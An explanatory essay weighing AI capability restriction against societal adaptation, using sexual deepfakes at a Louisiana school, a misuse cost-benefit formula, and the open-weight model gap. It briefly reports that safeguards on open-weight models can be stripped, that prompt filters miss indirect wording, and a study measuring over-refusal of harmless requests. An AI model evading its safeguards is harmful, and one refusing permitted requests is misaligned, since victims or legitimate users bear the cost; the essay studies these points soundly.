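# Adapting to generative AI misuse or restricting the tools: when each reduces harm

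## What is the difference between restricting a capability and adapting to it?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns it learned in training. People misuse it to defraud strangers, fake statements by politicians, and make nude pictures of people they know. A society can respond in two broad ways. *Capability restriction* covers any measure that limits which AI capabilities exist, who can use them or what they will produce. *Adaptation* covers any measure that reduces the harm from a capability without changing its availability, such as laws against the harmful act, education, technical defences and help for victims. Which reduces more harm depends a good deal on the type of misuse. Sexual images of a particular person are the hardest case, because they can harm that person even when everyone knows they are fake.

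One such case began on 26 August 2025 at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed it for the Associated Press in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy...*. Three girls told the guidance counsellor that nude pictures were going around on Snapchat. The app deletes messages seconds after someone views them, so the adults found nothing, and the principal doubted that the pictures existed. That afternoon one of the girls, aged 13, saw a classmate showing the pictures to a friend on the school bus, and she hit him. The district expelled her, she spent more than ten weeks at an alternative school, and her father found her a therapist for depression and anxiety. Investigators eventually uncovered fakes of eight students and two adults, and the sheriff's department charged two boys.

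The pictures were *sexual deepfakes*, meaning realistic synthetic images or videos that show an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Making one used to take some skill. It now takes a few minutes with a *nudification tool*, an app, website or bot built to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a sexual deepfake. Making or sharing a sexual deepfake is a form of *image-based sexual abuse*, which means making, taking or sharing intimate images of a person without consent, or threatening to do so. Researchers increasingly avoid the older label "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" wrongly implies that the person agreed, an argument that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adopts from activists. If the person is a child, the picture is also child sexual abuse material.

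Such a picture is likely to start with a model that has learned to draw bodies, pass through an app, and end up on a phone on a school bus. Somebody could act at each of these points.

- Developers can filter sexual images out of the training data. (The 2019 app DeepNude could not produce images of men, because its training data contained only women.)
- Companies that run a model on their own servers can train it to refuse, and can screen requests and outputs.
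- Sites that host models for download can turn away versions that users have tuned to undress real people.
- App stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment companies can stop leading customers to nudification tools.
- Lawmakers can threaten the student with prosecution, teachers can explain to him what the picture would do, and a school can keep class photos off the internet.
- Once the picture exists, a platform can block or delete it, and an adult who believes the first report can check a phone.
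- Afterwards the school can discipline the right person and pay for counselling, and a court can award damages.

### The causal chain

Most of this discussion uses the framework from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes harm from AI as the end of a five-step chain and sorts measures by the step each one comes just before.

| Step | What happens | In the school case | Measures that act just before it |
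|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Someone builds the capability | A developer trains a model that can render realistic nudes | Restriction |
| Diffusion | The capability reaches users | A nudification tool puts it on a phone | Restriction |
| Use | Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm | A student uploads a classmate's photo | Avoidance |
| Initial harm | The first harmful event occurs | Other students see the picture | Defence |
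| Impact | Further damage follows | Mockery, missed school, depression | Remedy |

Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent email tailored to one recipient. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely. A company can make its staff's contact details hard to find, or the state can make prosecution likely enough to put the criminal off. Military strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. *Defence* lowers the chance that the email works if the criminal does send it, through staff training, warning tools and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. *Remedy* reduces the harm if he gets in. For instance, the company might have left false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

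Bernardi and colleagues call everything in the first two steps "capability-modifying", a slightly wider term than restriction, since a developer can modify a model without limiting it. *Open-weight models* matter most at the diffusion step. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily than from one that a company keeps on its own servers, and nobody can recall the weights after release. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find another.

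Sexual deepfakes may leave little or no gap in the chain between use and initial harm. A phishing email can arrive and fail, so defence can act before any harm occurs. Bernardi and colleagues define initial harm roughly as an event that by default leaves someone worse off or violates a right of theirs. If making the picture without consent already violates the girl's right, use and initial harm happen at the same moment, and defence has nothing to act on. If the harm starts when classmates see the picture, there is a gap, perhaps of a few minutes. Bernardi and colleagues grant that one can map a real case onto the chain in several equally valid ways, but the choice changes which measures seem worth funding.

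### The comparison with climate policy

Bernardi and colleagues borrow the distinction from climate policy, where it is decades old. Mitigation, as the IPCC (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change) defines it, is human intervention to reduce emissions or to enhance the sinks that absorb greenhouse gases. Adaptation, in the IPCC's *Glossary*, is adjustment to the actual or expected climate in order to moderate harm or to benefit from the change. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives flood defences and a change of crops as examples. Restricting an AI capability corresponds to mitigation, since both act at the source. (The word itself is a trap for readers who move between the fields: writers on AI use "mitigation" for almost any measure that lowers a risk.)

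The comparison with climate change explains well why one would want both restriction and adaptation. Some warming will come whatever governments do about emissions, and some harmful capability will spread whatever they do about models. The comparison is weaker on how restriction and adaptation work. A country that cuts its emissions reduces the total even if its neighbours do not, but a single open release of an AI model can give everyone a capability that every other developer has withheld. Avoidance, and the threat of punishment in particular, also has a role in adapting to AI that it lacks in climate adaptation, because people choose whether to misuse an AI system and can be deterred.

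The AI debate should make more use of the IPCC's distinction between soft and hard limits to climate adaptation. At a soft limit, measures that would avoid an intolerable risk may exist but are not currently available, while at a hard limit no such measure is possible. A school that doesn't know how to handle a deepfake report is at a soft limit. If being seen in a fake nude injures a girl no matter how well her school, her friends and the courts respond, that part of the harm is beyond a hard limit, and only fewer pictures would reduce it.

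### Measures that are hard to place

Bernardi and colleagues count criminal law as avoidance rather than remedy, even though a prosecution comes after the damage. Punishing one offender makes the threat of punishment credible to the next, and that threat reduces harm. The Louisiana case supports their view. The sheriff's department brought the first charge on the day of the girl's disciplinary hearing, and the panel still expelled her.

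Whether a law restricts a capability also depends on whom it binds. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws on sexual deepfakes from 44 American states and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or toolmakers. The great majority aim to deter people from making, requesting or sharing a picture, which is avoidance. Tennessee makes it an offence to produce or distribute software designed to make such pictures, and in May 2026 Minnesota banned anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify images with it. Those laws restrict the capability, as does the European Union's ban on nudification tools, even though all of them are enforced with penalties. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider of an image generator that someone has used to make a deepfake if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards. That law falls between the two approaches because it pushes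 companies to restrict their own products.

Removing a posted image is defence or remedy, depending on when one thinks the initial harm occurs. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal duty took effect in May 2026, gives platforms 48 hours to delete an intimate image after a report. If the harm is being seen, deleting the picture before anyone at the girl's school has opened it is defence. Deleting it after two days in a group chat is remedy, and only a partial one, because classmates remember what they saw and may have saved copies. In Thibodaux, there was soon nothing left on Snapchat to take down, but the pictures kept circulating among the students.

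A watermark is a faint pattern that a developer's system adds to an image's pixels so that software can later recognise the image as synthetic. Bernardi and colleagues class watermarks as changes to the model and its release, and the tools that detect them as defence. That split seems right, though untidy. A watermark doesn't restrict what the user can make, and it reduces harm only if someone later checks for it and acts. People can also tamper with it or remove it. A reliable watermark could show that a candidate's speech was faked. It would help the girl on the bus less, because her classmates mocked her without believing that she had posed.

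App store bans are a form of restriction because they change who can get hold of a capability, even though the underlying model stays the same. The same is true when a payment company drops a nudification site. The distinction can be confusing because avoidance also includes making misuse harder by withholding something the user needs. A workable rule is to ask whether the measure changes what a person with bad intentions can get an AI system to do. Shutting down a nudification app does change this. Taking a girl's portrait out of the yearbook, an option that some schools in Australia and South Korea now offer, is avoidance because the tool works as well as before and the person using it lacks only her photo.

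The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the subject differently. It uses "societal resilience" for the whole effort outside the model, which it splits into measures to resist, absorb, recover and adapt. "Adapt" here means changing institutions so that they are less vulnerable next time, and the report includes legal liability for synthetic content in this category. Bernardi and colleagues would probably call such liability avoidance, and they use "resilience" to mean a society's *capacity* to adapt. These differences are in terminology rather than facts, but they make it easy to misread one author with another's definitions in mind.

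### Priority, money and burden

Few people in this debate want only restriction or only adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation because safeguards fail, more and more actors can afford to build capable models, and restriction blocks good uses along with bad ones, but they still call adaptation a complement to restriction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult. The think tank CFG, which defends open-weight models, argues in *Beyond the binary* for keeping advanced AI open where someone can manage the risks, and for pairing that openness with safeguards and investment in public readiness. Ding and colleagues favor restriction more. They think laws against individual offenders cannot prevent abuse at scale while the tools, hosts and payment channels remain, but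 they do not propose repealing those laws.

The same dispute arose in climate policy. In 2007, a group of policy scholars complained in *Nature* that adaptation had become taboo and asked for it to count as much as cutting emissions, according to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) argues more cautiously that we should prepare for both, because nobody can predict regional changes well enough to know which adaptations people will need or whether adapting will cost more than cutting emissions. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Few people have measured whether resilience measures work against AI harms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most of them as untested. A test for when restriction is warranted has to be usable without that evidence.

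People still disagree about which response should come first, who should pay for it and who should put up with its drawbacks. In climate policy, adaptation received a quarter of the finance that rich countries provided to developing ones in both 2023 and 2024, down from a third in 2020, while mitigation received nearly two thirds, according to OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). The figures for AI are patchier. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money is meant to support.

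Restriction burdens developers and legitimate users, such as the virology student whose questions a filter blocks. Adaptation tends to burden whoever is nearest to the harm. In Thibodaux that was a school whose cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018, and then a 13-year-old. Schools elsewhere are not obviously better prepared. *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reports new survey data in which many educators know little about the risk. The IPCC uses the term maladaptation for adjustments that shift vulnerability onto others or make outcomes less equal, usually unintentionally. A girl who keeps her face out of the yearbook is safer, but she has given something up because of what a boy might do. In Pennsylvania, the question of who should have acted is now in federal court, where more than a dozen parents and their daughters are suing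 a private school and several AI companies they have not yet been able to name. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes their allegation that the school stood by while male students generated hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls.

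## How can the two responses be compared for a given misuse?

Blocking a tool prevents some abuse but also disrupts some ordinary use, so a comparison has to weigh the two effects. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, sets out the most explicit method for doing this. It defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. It acknowledges that people will disagree about what counts as harmful, so it keeps to fairly clear cases.

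Their *Misuse Chain* has three stages: someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Bernardi and colleagues later used five stages. A blog post by the same pair, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, applies the chain to sexual deepfakes, where a developer's safeguards act at the first stage, a platform's blocking at the second and the courts at the third. The first stage covers more than capability restriction, including watermarks and things unrelated to AI, such as the chemicals a poisoner needs. The other two stages correspond roughly to adaptation.

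Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also gets in the way of good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They include third parties when counting both the harms and the benefits of an intervention. If academics lose access to a leading model, everyone else loses the benefit of their scrutiny. But stopping misuse can also make a technology more useful to people who never misused it. They cite an estimate that internet users would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in anti-spam technology.

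### The formula

Two ratios, multiplied together, give the size of the tradeoff:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

"Use" here means legitimate use. The *Value Ratio* compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from use before any intervention, and it is 1 when they are equal. *True positives* are the misuses that a measure catches, as a percentage of all misuses. *False positives* are the uses that it catches by mistake, as a percentage of all uses. The *average effect* is the fraction of the harm or benefit that is removed when the measure catches a misuse or a use. When a measure blocks a harmless image request, for example, the effect is close to 0 if the person rewords it and gets the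 picture a minute later, and 1 if he gives up.

(In words, the paper defines the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage fall in use value divided by the percentage fall in harm. That is the equation upside down. The equation is the version to use, since a higher number then means a better-targeted measure.)

The product equals the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage. The equation leaves out the cost of building and enforcing the restriction, so one would have to add that separately.

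### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dedicated nudification tool has 95 misuses for every 5 legitimate uses (such as people altering pictures of themselves), and that each misuse does 10 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is then 95/5 × 10, or 190. A ban that stops 90% of both kinds of use has a Targetedness Ratio of only 1, but the product of the two ratios is still 190, so the ban's lack of targeting hardly matters for a tool like this.

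A general image editor has the opposite profile. Suppose there is 1 misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse is 500 times as harmful as a legitimate use is valuable. The Value Ratio is 0.05, so the editor does 20 times as much good as harm. Its owner could install a precise filter that stops 80% of misuses and 0.5% of legitimate uses. A crude filter would stop the same share of misuses but 2% of legitimate uses. Or the owner could switch off all editing of people, which would stop 90% of misuses and 30% of legitimate uses.

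| Restriction | Value Ratio | Targetedness Ratio | Product | Product once adaptation removes 60% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the nudification tool | 190 | 1 | 190 | 76 |
| Precise filter on the editor | 0.05 | 160 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Crude filter on the editor | 0.05 | 40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| No editing of people | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Switching off the editing of people stops more abuse than either filter, but on these numbers its harms outweigh its benefits. The precise filter is worthwhile, even though it blocks more than 60 harmless edits for every misuse it catches.

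### When adaptation can replace restriction

The last column of the table is for a case in which schools, platforms and courts respond well enough to remove 60% of the harm from each misuse. A misuse of the editor is then 200 times as harmful as a use is valuable, instead of 500 times. The product for the crude filter falls from 2 to 0.8, so that filter now does more harm than good. The product for the precise filter is 3.2, so it is still worth having.

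The losses here are per 10,000 edits, which come with one misuse, and one unit is the value of one legitimate edit. With no measures, the misuse does 500 units of harm. The crude filter alone reduces that harm to 100 units but destroys 200 units of legitimate value, for a total loss of 300. Adaptation alone leaves a loss of 200. Using both leaves 240, so adding the crude filter to good adaptation makes matters worse. With the precise filter, the loss is 150 alone and 90 with adaptation, so the best policy is to use both.

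More generally, if R is the product before adaptation, adaptation can replace the restriction once it removes more than 1 − 1/R of the harm. That threshold is 50% for the crude filter, 87.5% for the precise filter, and about 99.5% for the ban on the nudification tool. No school or court is likely to achieve a 99.5% reduction.

This comparison leaves out the hours that counsellors, moderators and police spend on adaptation. If those hours are worth more than 100 units in the example, the crude filter alone would be the better choice. Each response also reduces the benefit of the other. Adaptation saves 300 units without a filter, but the same effort saves only 60 behind a filter that already stops 80% of misuses.

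### Three conditions for restriction

Developers rarely have figures like these. Anderljung and Hazell ask researchers to estimate the tradeoff for real filters, and meanwhile offer three conditions that favour restriction: measures at later stages are not effective enough, the harm is large, and a targeted restriction is available.

They illustrate the weakness of later measures with nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that states try to keep them from spreading. In the formula, the average harm of a misuse stays high if adaptation fails. That harm can be large relative to the benefits, in which case it is acceptable for a restriction to make the product worthless. It can also be large in absolute terms even though the benefits are larger still, as in their example of drug-discovery software that can also design poisons. They think this software deserves an expensive effort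 to build a well-targeted restriction. To target a restriction, a company can watch for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material, which is fairer than judging each request by itself.

In the blog post, Anderljung and Hazell say that restriction is most warranted when "some or all" of the conditions hold. This loose standard fits the formula, in which a very high value for one factor can make up for a low value in another. They also tell developers and policymakers to prefer intervening at the later stages where possible, because more information is available by then. A company that receives a question about how to break into a network can't tell whether it came from a criminal or a security consultant, whereas someone who acts later can see what the person did with the answer.

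That reason seems weaker for sexual deepfakes, because a request to undress the person in an uploaded photo already contains most of the relevant information. The main thing missing is whether that person agreed.

Harmful images are one of Anderljung and Hazell's three case studies, and their answer depends on the tool. They think we should simply prefer that the capability offered by DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app, not exist. They are more cautious about restricting general image generators. A filter on written requests is likely to miss indirect wording, such as a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, and may block an innocent request that mentions the breast stroke. They expect such filters to produce many more false positives than true positives. Under the formula, though, that doesn't settle whether a filter is worthwhile. The precise filter in the worked example has the same defect,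 but the product is still 8 because each misuse is so much worse than a lost edit.

For general models, they put more weight on restrictions that help someone further down the chain. A company can add invisible watermarks to images, or give each copy of a model its own fingerprint so that investigators can trace a picture to a user. It can also train a classifier to identify which model made an image. They acknowledge the limits of the classifiers available in 2023. One that OpenAI built to recognise AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so it was just under three times as likely to flag AI text as human text.

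This treatment groups sexual images of real people with fakes meant to mislead the public. But detecting a fake does little for a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake. A fingerprint could identify the boy who made it, but only if an adult has a copy to examine, and the school in Thibodaux found none.

### Users who go elsewhere

The formula counts the misuses that a restriction stops at one tool. It has no separate term for *displacement*, the movement of users to another tool, place or method after one closes, but the average effect can account for it. If half of the misusers blocked by the crude filter get the same picture from another site, while every blocked legitimate user gives up, the product drops from 2 to 1. If the legitimate users also move, they lose less and the product rises again.

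A high product can also describe a nearly useless ban. Suppose that 95% of the people whom the ban on the nudification tool stops go straight to a competitor. The product is still 9.5, since so little of value is lost, but the ban now prevents less than 5% of the harm. The ratio shows whether a restriction is worth its price, and anyone who wants to know how much abuse will remain has to look at the absolute numbers. (How many users really do move is a matter for measurement, and the evidence on closed tools comes later.)

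Later work has tried to account for substitutes from the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus on judging a model's openness by its *marginal risk*, meaning how much its release raises or lowers a risk compared with what existing alternatives already allow. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

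Assessing marginal risk can also mislead when tools are interchangeable. If ten nudification apps are equally good, closing any one of them changes almost nothing because nine remain, so a regulator who assessed each app separately would close none of them. It makes more sense to assess a rule that covers the whole class.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which people a restriction holds back. The model there supposes that a developer withholds an AI system and that each group of would-be users waits a random time before it finds an adequate substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing a system of usefulness q therefore adds, on average,

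q × e^(−λt)

to what the group would have had anyway. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who can steal or copy a model, and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, a release would add about 39% of the system's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, if it is equally useful to both. Withholding it would then hold the defenders back more. Opportunists who would never go looking for a substitute have a λ near 0, so a release gives them nearly the full capability.

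A safeguard that experts can remove may therefore still be worth having. In Commey's model, it is worthwhile if the casual misuse it deters outweighs the friction and any other loss of benefits for legitimate users. The baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and remove 13% of the defensive value. The policy rankings also vary with the assumptions. Keeping a model under the developer's control was best in 18% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions in the main test. That share was 8% with narrower ranges for the assumptions and 32% with wider ones.

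Commey's main argument for release doesn't apply to sexual deepfakes, because hardly anybody needs a nudification tool for defence. But the opportunist in Commey's model has no substitute for a restricted tool, whereas a 13-year-old with a search engine may find another nudification app in minutes. How much a restriction achieves therefore depends on whether he looks for one.

### A price for humiliation

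To calculate the Value Ratio, somebody has to decide how many lost edits are as bad as one girl's humiliation. Governments have put a monetary value on this kind of harm. In *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), its impact assessment for reforming the criminal law, the Law Commission for England and Wales valued the emotional harm to a victim at £3,700 in 2015/16 prices. It used a Home Office estimate for "other sexual offences" because it had none for intimate images.

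The Law Commission made little use of the price it found. It did not estimate the total benefit of the reform it recommended, so the summary page shows a net loss of £26.09 million over ten years. It does note that a 1% fall in reports of the main new offence would spare 96 people a year, a benefit worth over £400,000. At that rate, a fall of just under 8% would cover the reform's annual cost of £3.14 million.

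The DEFIANCE Act, an American bill, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue for damages starting at $150,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns*. That is more than 20 times the British figure for much the same injury. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but it has stalled in the House, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol...* (2026).

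The choice of price can decide the comparison. Suppose an ordinary edit is worth 10 pence (another invented number). At £3,700, one misuse is as bad as losing 37,000 edits, and even switching off all editing of people passes easily, with a product of about 11. If misuse is 100 times rarer than the example supposed, the product is 0.11 and the restriction fails. Anyone who presents a single confident figure for a real image editor is probably hiding a guess about either the price or the rate of misuse.

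Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends *breakeven analysis*, in which an agency asks how large a benefit would have to be to justify the cost, rather than estimating the benefit's monetary value. Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations under President Obama, gives the example of a rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of the costs. The Department of Transportation went ahead with the rule, partly because the people hit by reversing cars are often small children and the driver is sometimes the parent.

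For the image editor, the precise filter breaks even if a sexual deepfake is 62.5 times as bad as a lost edit, and the crude filter if it is 250 times as bad. Most people would accept both filters without having to settle on an exact ratio. Switching off all editing of people requires a factor of about 3,300, and people might start to disagree about whether that is justified. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) applies the same reasoning to measured refusals. Attaching an image to a request made one model refuse 51 percentage points more of the harmless borderline requests, while harmful answers fell by 18 points. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, a harmful answer would have to be nearly three times as bad as a wrongful refusal for this to be worthwhile.

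Some critics object to putting a price on dignity at all. In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, Bayefsky discusses an American rule on access for disabled people. The government had calculated that a certain type of bathroom would justify its cost if users valued "safety, independence, and the avoidance of stigma and humiliation" at just under 5 cents a visit. Bayefsky argues that nobody can separate the value of avoiding humiliation from that of the other benefits. Her more serious objection is that any price, however high, gives dignity the wrong kind of value. She would let officials weigh dignity against a sum of money without treating the two as equivalent, so that when they decide against dignity, they still recognize a loss that the money doesn't fully make up for.

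Sunstein replies, in effect, that any decision assigns some value to dignity, whether or not the official writes it down. He is right about the decision, but Bayefsky's remainder is still useful because it gives a reason to help victims that the ratio leaves out. Even if a company is right not to block all editing of people in its image editor, a girl whose picture is misused has lost something for everyone else's convenience.

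Juries often put a dollar amount on such injuries, but Bayefsky points out that damages also serve to deter future offenders. That is a reason not to treat $150,000 as a measure of what the victim suffered.

### Adding up harms across people

Even if people agree on how to weigh harms against benefits, the formula adds them up across different people. In the worked example, 501 users who each lose one edit outweigh one girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her. None of the 501 has a complaint nearly as serious as hers, and nobody experiences their combined annoyance. On the view that losses should be compared person by person, no number of trivial losses should outweigh a grave one, and the crude filter should stay even when its product is 0.8.

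But a rule against adding up losses across people could not prefer sparing ten girls to sparing one. Restriction can also cause more than trivial losses, since a filter that blocks images of bodies may stop a surgeon or a breast cancer charity from using the tool. A middle position is to add up only losses serious enough to compare with the victim's and ignore mere inconvenience. This would favour stricter filters than the formula does, but would still count the surgeon's loss.

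Who bears the harm matters as well as how much there is. Up to 90% of the victims of intimate image abuse are women, according to research that the Law Commission cites, while the benefits of a permissive image editor go to everyone. Sunstein says that adding up welfare across people is controversial. He accepts that a government might adopt a rule to promote equal opportunity for disabled people even if the losers lost more than the winners gained. The same could hold for a restriction that helps girls post photographs without fear.

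This is an old argument in regulation. Steven Kelman objected to cost-benefit analysis, arguing that some actions are morally right even when their costs exceed their benefits. DeLong replied in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* that people can use the method without being utilitarians, as a practical aid to whatever values they hold. Anderljung and Hazell's formula supports this to some extent, since it leaves out the pleasure a boy gets from making the picture, which a strict utilitarian would have to count.

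Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, would also count the distress of people who care about the victims, measured by what they would pay to prevent the harm. They concede that this distress isn't the main reason to protect anyone. Their method also makes a victim's protection depend partly on how many strangers mind the harm, so it helps least where a community has got used to the abuse.

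A recent British law restricts one kind of tool by its purpose, without requiring anyone to weigh the harm against the lost use. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply something for use as such a generator. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026) defends the offence as a proportionate way to prevent crime, but estimates neither the harm nor the lost use. Prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for that purpose. A defendant escapes conviction by proving that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make intimate images without consent. The purpose test would largely settle a case about a nudification app. If a general image editor came within the offence, a court would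 have to decide which steps were reasonable, and therefore how many harmless edits a company must be ready to block.

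## How long does a restriction hold, and what can be done in that time?

Anderljung and Hazell's formula gives the value of a restriction at one moment. A filter that stops 80% of misuses this year may stop far fewer next year, because by then the people it blocks can get the same capability elsewhere. How long a restriction holds therefore depends on how fast the capability spreads.

### Why restrictions weaken

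Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling because chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more people can afford a given capability each year, and a performance effect, in which every developer gets more performance for the same money. Because of the performance effect, the biggest spenders tend to reach new capabilities first.

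A high starting price delays the spread less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train at first and that the cost falls by two thirds every year. A group with $1 million can afford it after a little over four years. If the capability had cost $200 million at first, the group would have had to wait only about eight months longer. (The wait is ln(C/B) ÷ ln(f) years, where C is the starting cost, B is the group's budget and f is the factor by which the cost falls each year.)

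Most people who misuse AI don't have to train a model, though. They only need one developer that can afford the training and is willing to publish the weights. That developer can save money by training its model on a leading model's answers (distillation), and a thief could skip the training by stealing the weights. Running a model also gets cheaper. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year. So a restriction lasts only until the least cautious capable developer publishes its weights, which currently takes months.

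### The present gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, but Kimi's weights had already been public for 29 of those days. The restriction on that level of capability therefore held for only 64 days. For four other prominent releases since 2024, the corresponding period ranges from 71 to 175 days.

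The gap seems to be longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed models. A few months earlier, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor to GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI reports a gap of four months on short tasks and just under seven on simulated attacks against a whole network. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

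All these figures depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post drawing on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Some open-weight models may do well on public questions because the questions were in their training data. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer.

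### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this gap an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is replying to people who want to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely. Her main example of this view is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposes tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

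Toner accepts that AI could soon help someone attack a power grid or make a bioweapon. But she objects that restricting such AI means controlling a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks controls on the most advanced systems are more practical because those systems will always need huge computing clusters.

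The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee what a coming model will let attackers do, and it ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by holding back the weights of new models for a while, which Toner supports, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a pathogen. During the buffer, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies rework their security. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these measures as a sketch.

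### Resilience or nonproliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restriction. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that societies should treat AI much as they have treated other powerful technologies and should deal with misuse mainly through resilience. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action, such as barring a company from selling a model. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has these features:

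- It responds to anticipated harm rather than demonstrated harm.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool with many good uses.
- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to escalate. If an export control on chips gains only a few months, a government that wants more time has to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. They compare this with the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government eventually gave up most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

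Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have been better than any human at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download one. Defenders adopted them too, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that a society that relies on nonproliferation will be unprepared when a cheaper training method defeats the restrictions.

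They concede that computer security was poor for a while in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They also concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended, and that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. In practice this is close to Toner's position. They still disagree with advocates of restriction about how much to give up for a few extra months and whether anyone will use that time.

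### Arguments for buying more time

Some defences take longer to build than any buffer is likely to last. A universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples, would take more than six months. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and that she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. For a weapon that could kill millions, this seems a good reason to accept much stricter controls than for phishing, even if those controls eventually fail.

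Delaying a release also prevents harm when nobody uses the time to improve defences. If a capability would lead to 100 attacks a month once it is public, holding it back for six months prevents 600 attacks. Legitimate users have to wait too, but the developer can still release the capability later and could not undo a release.

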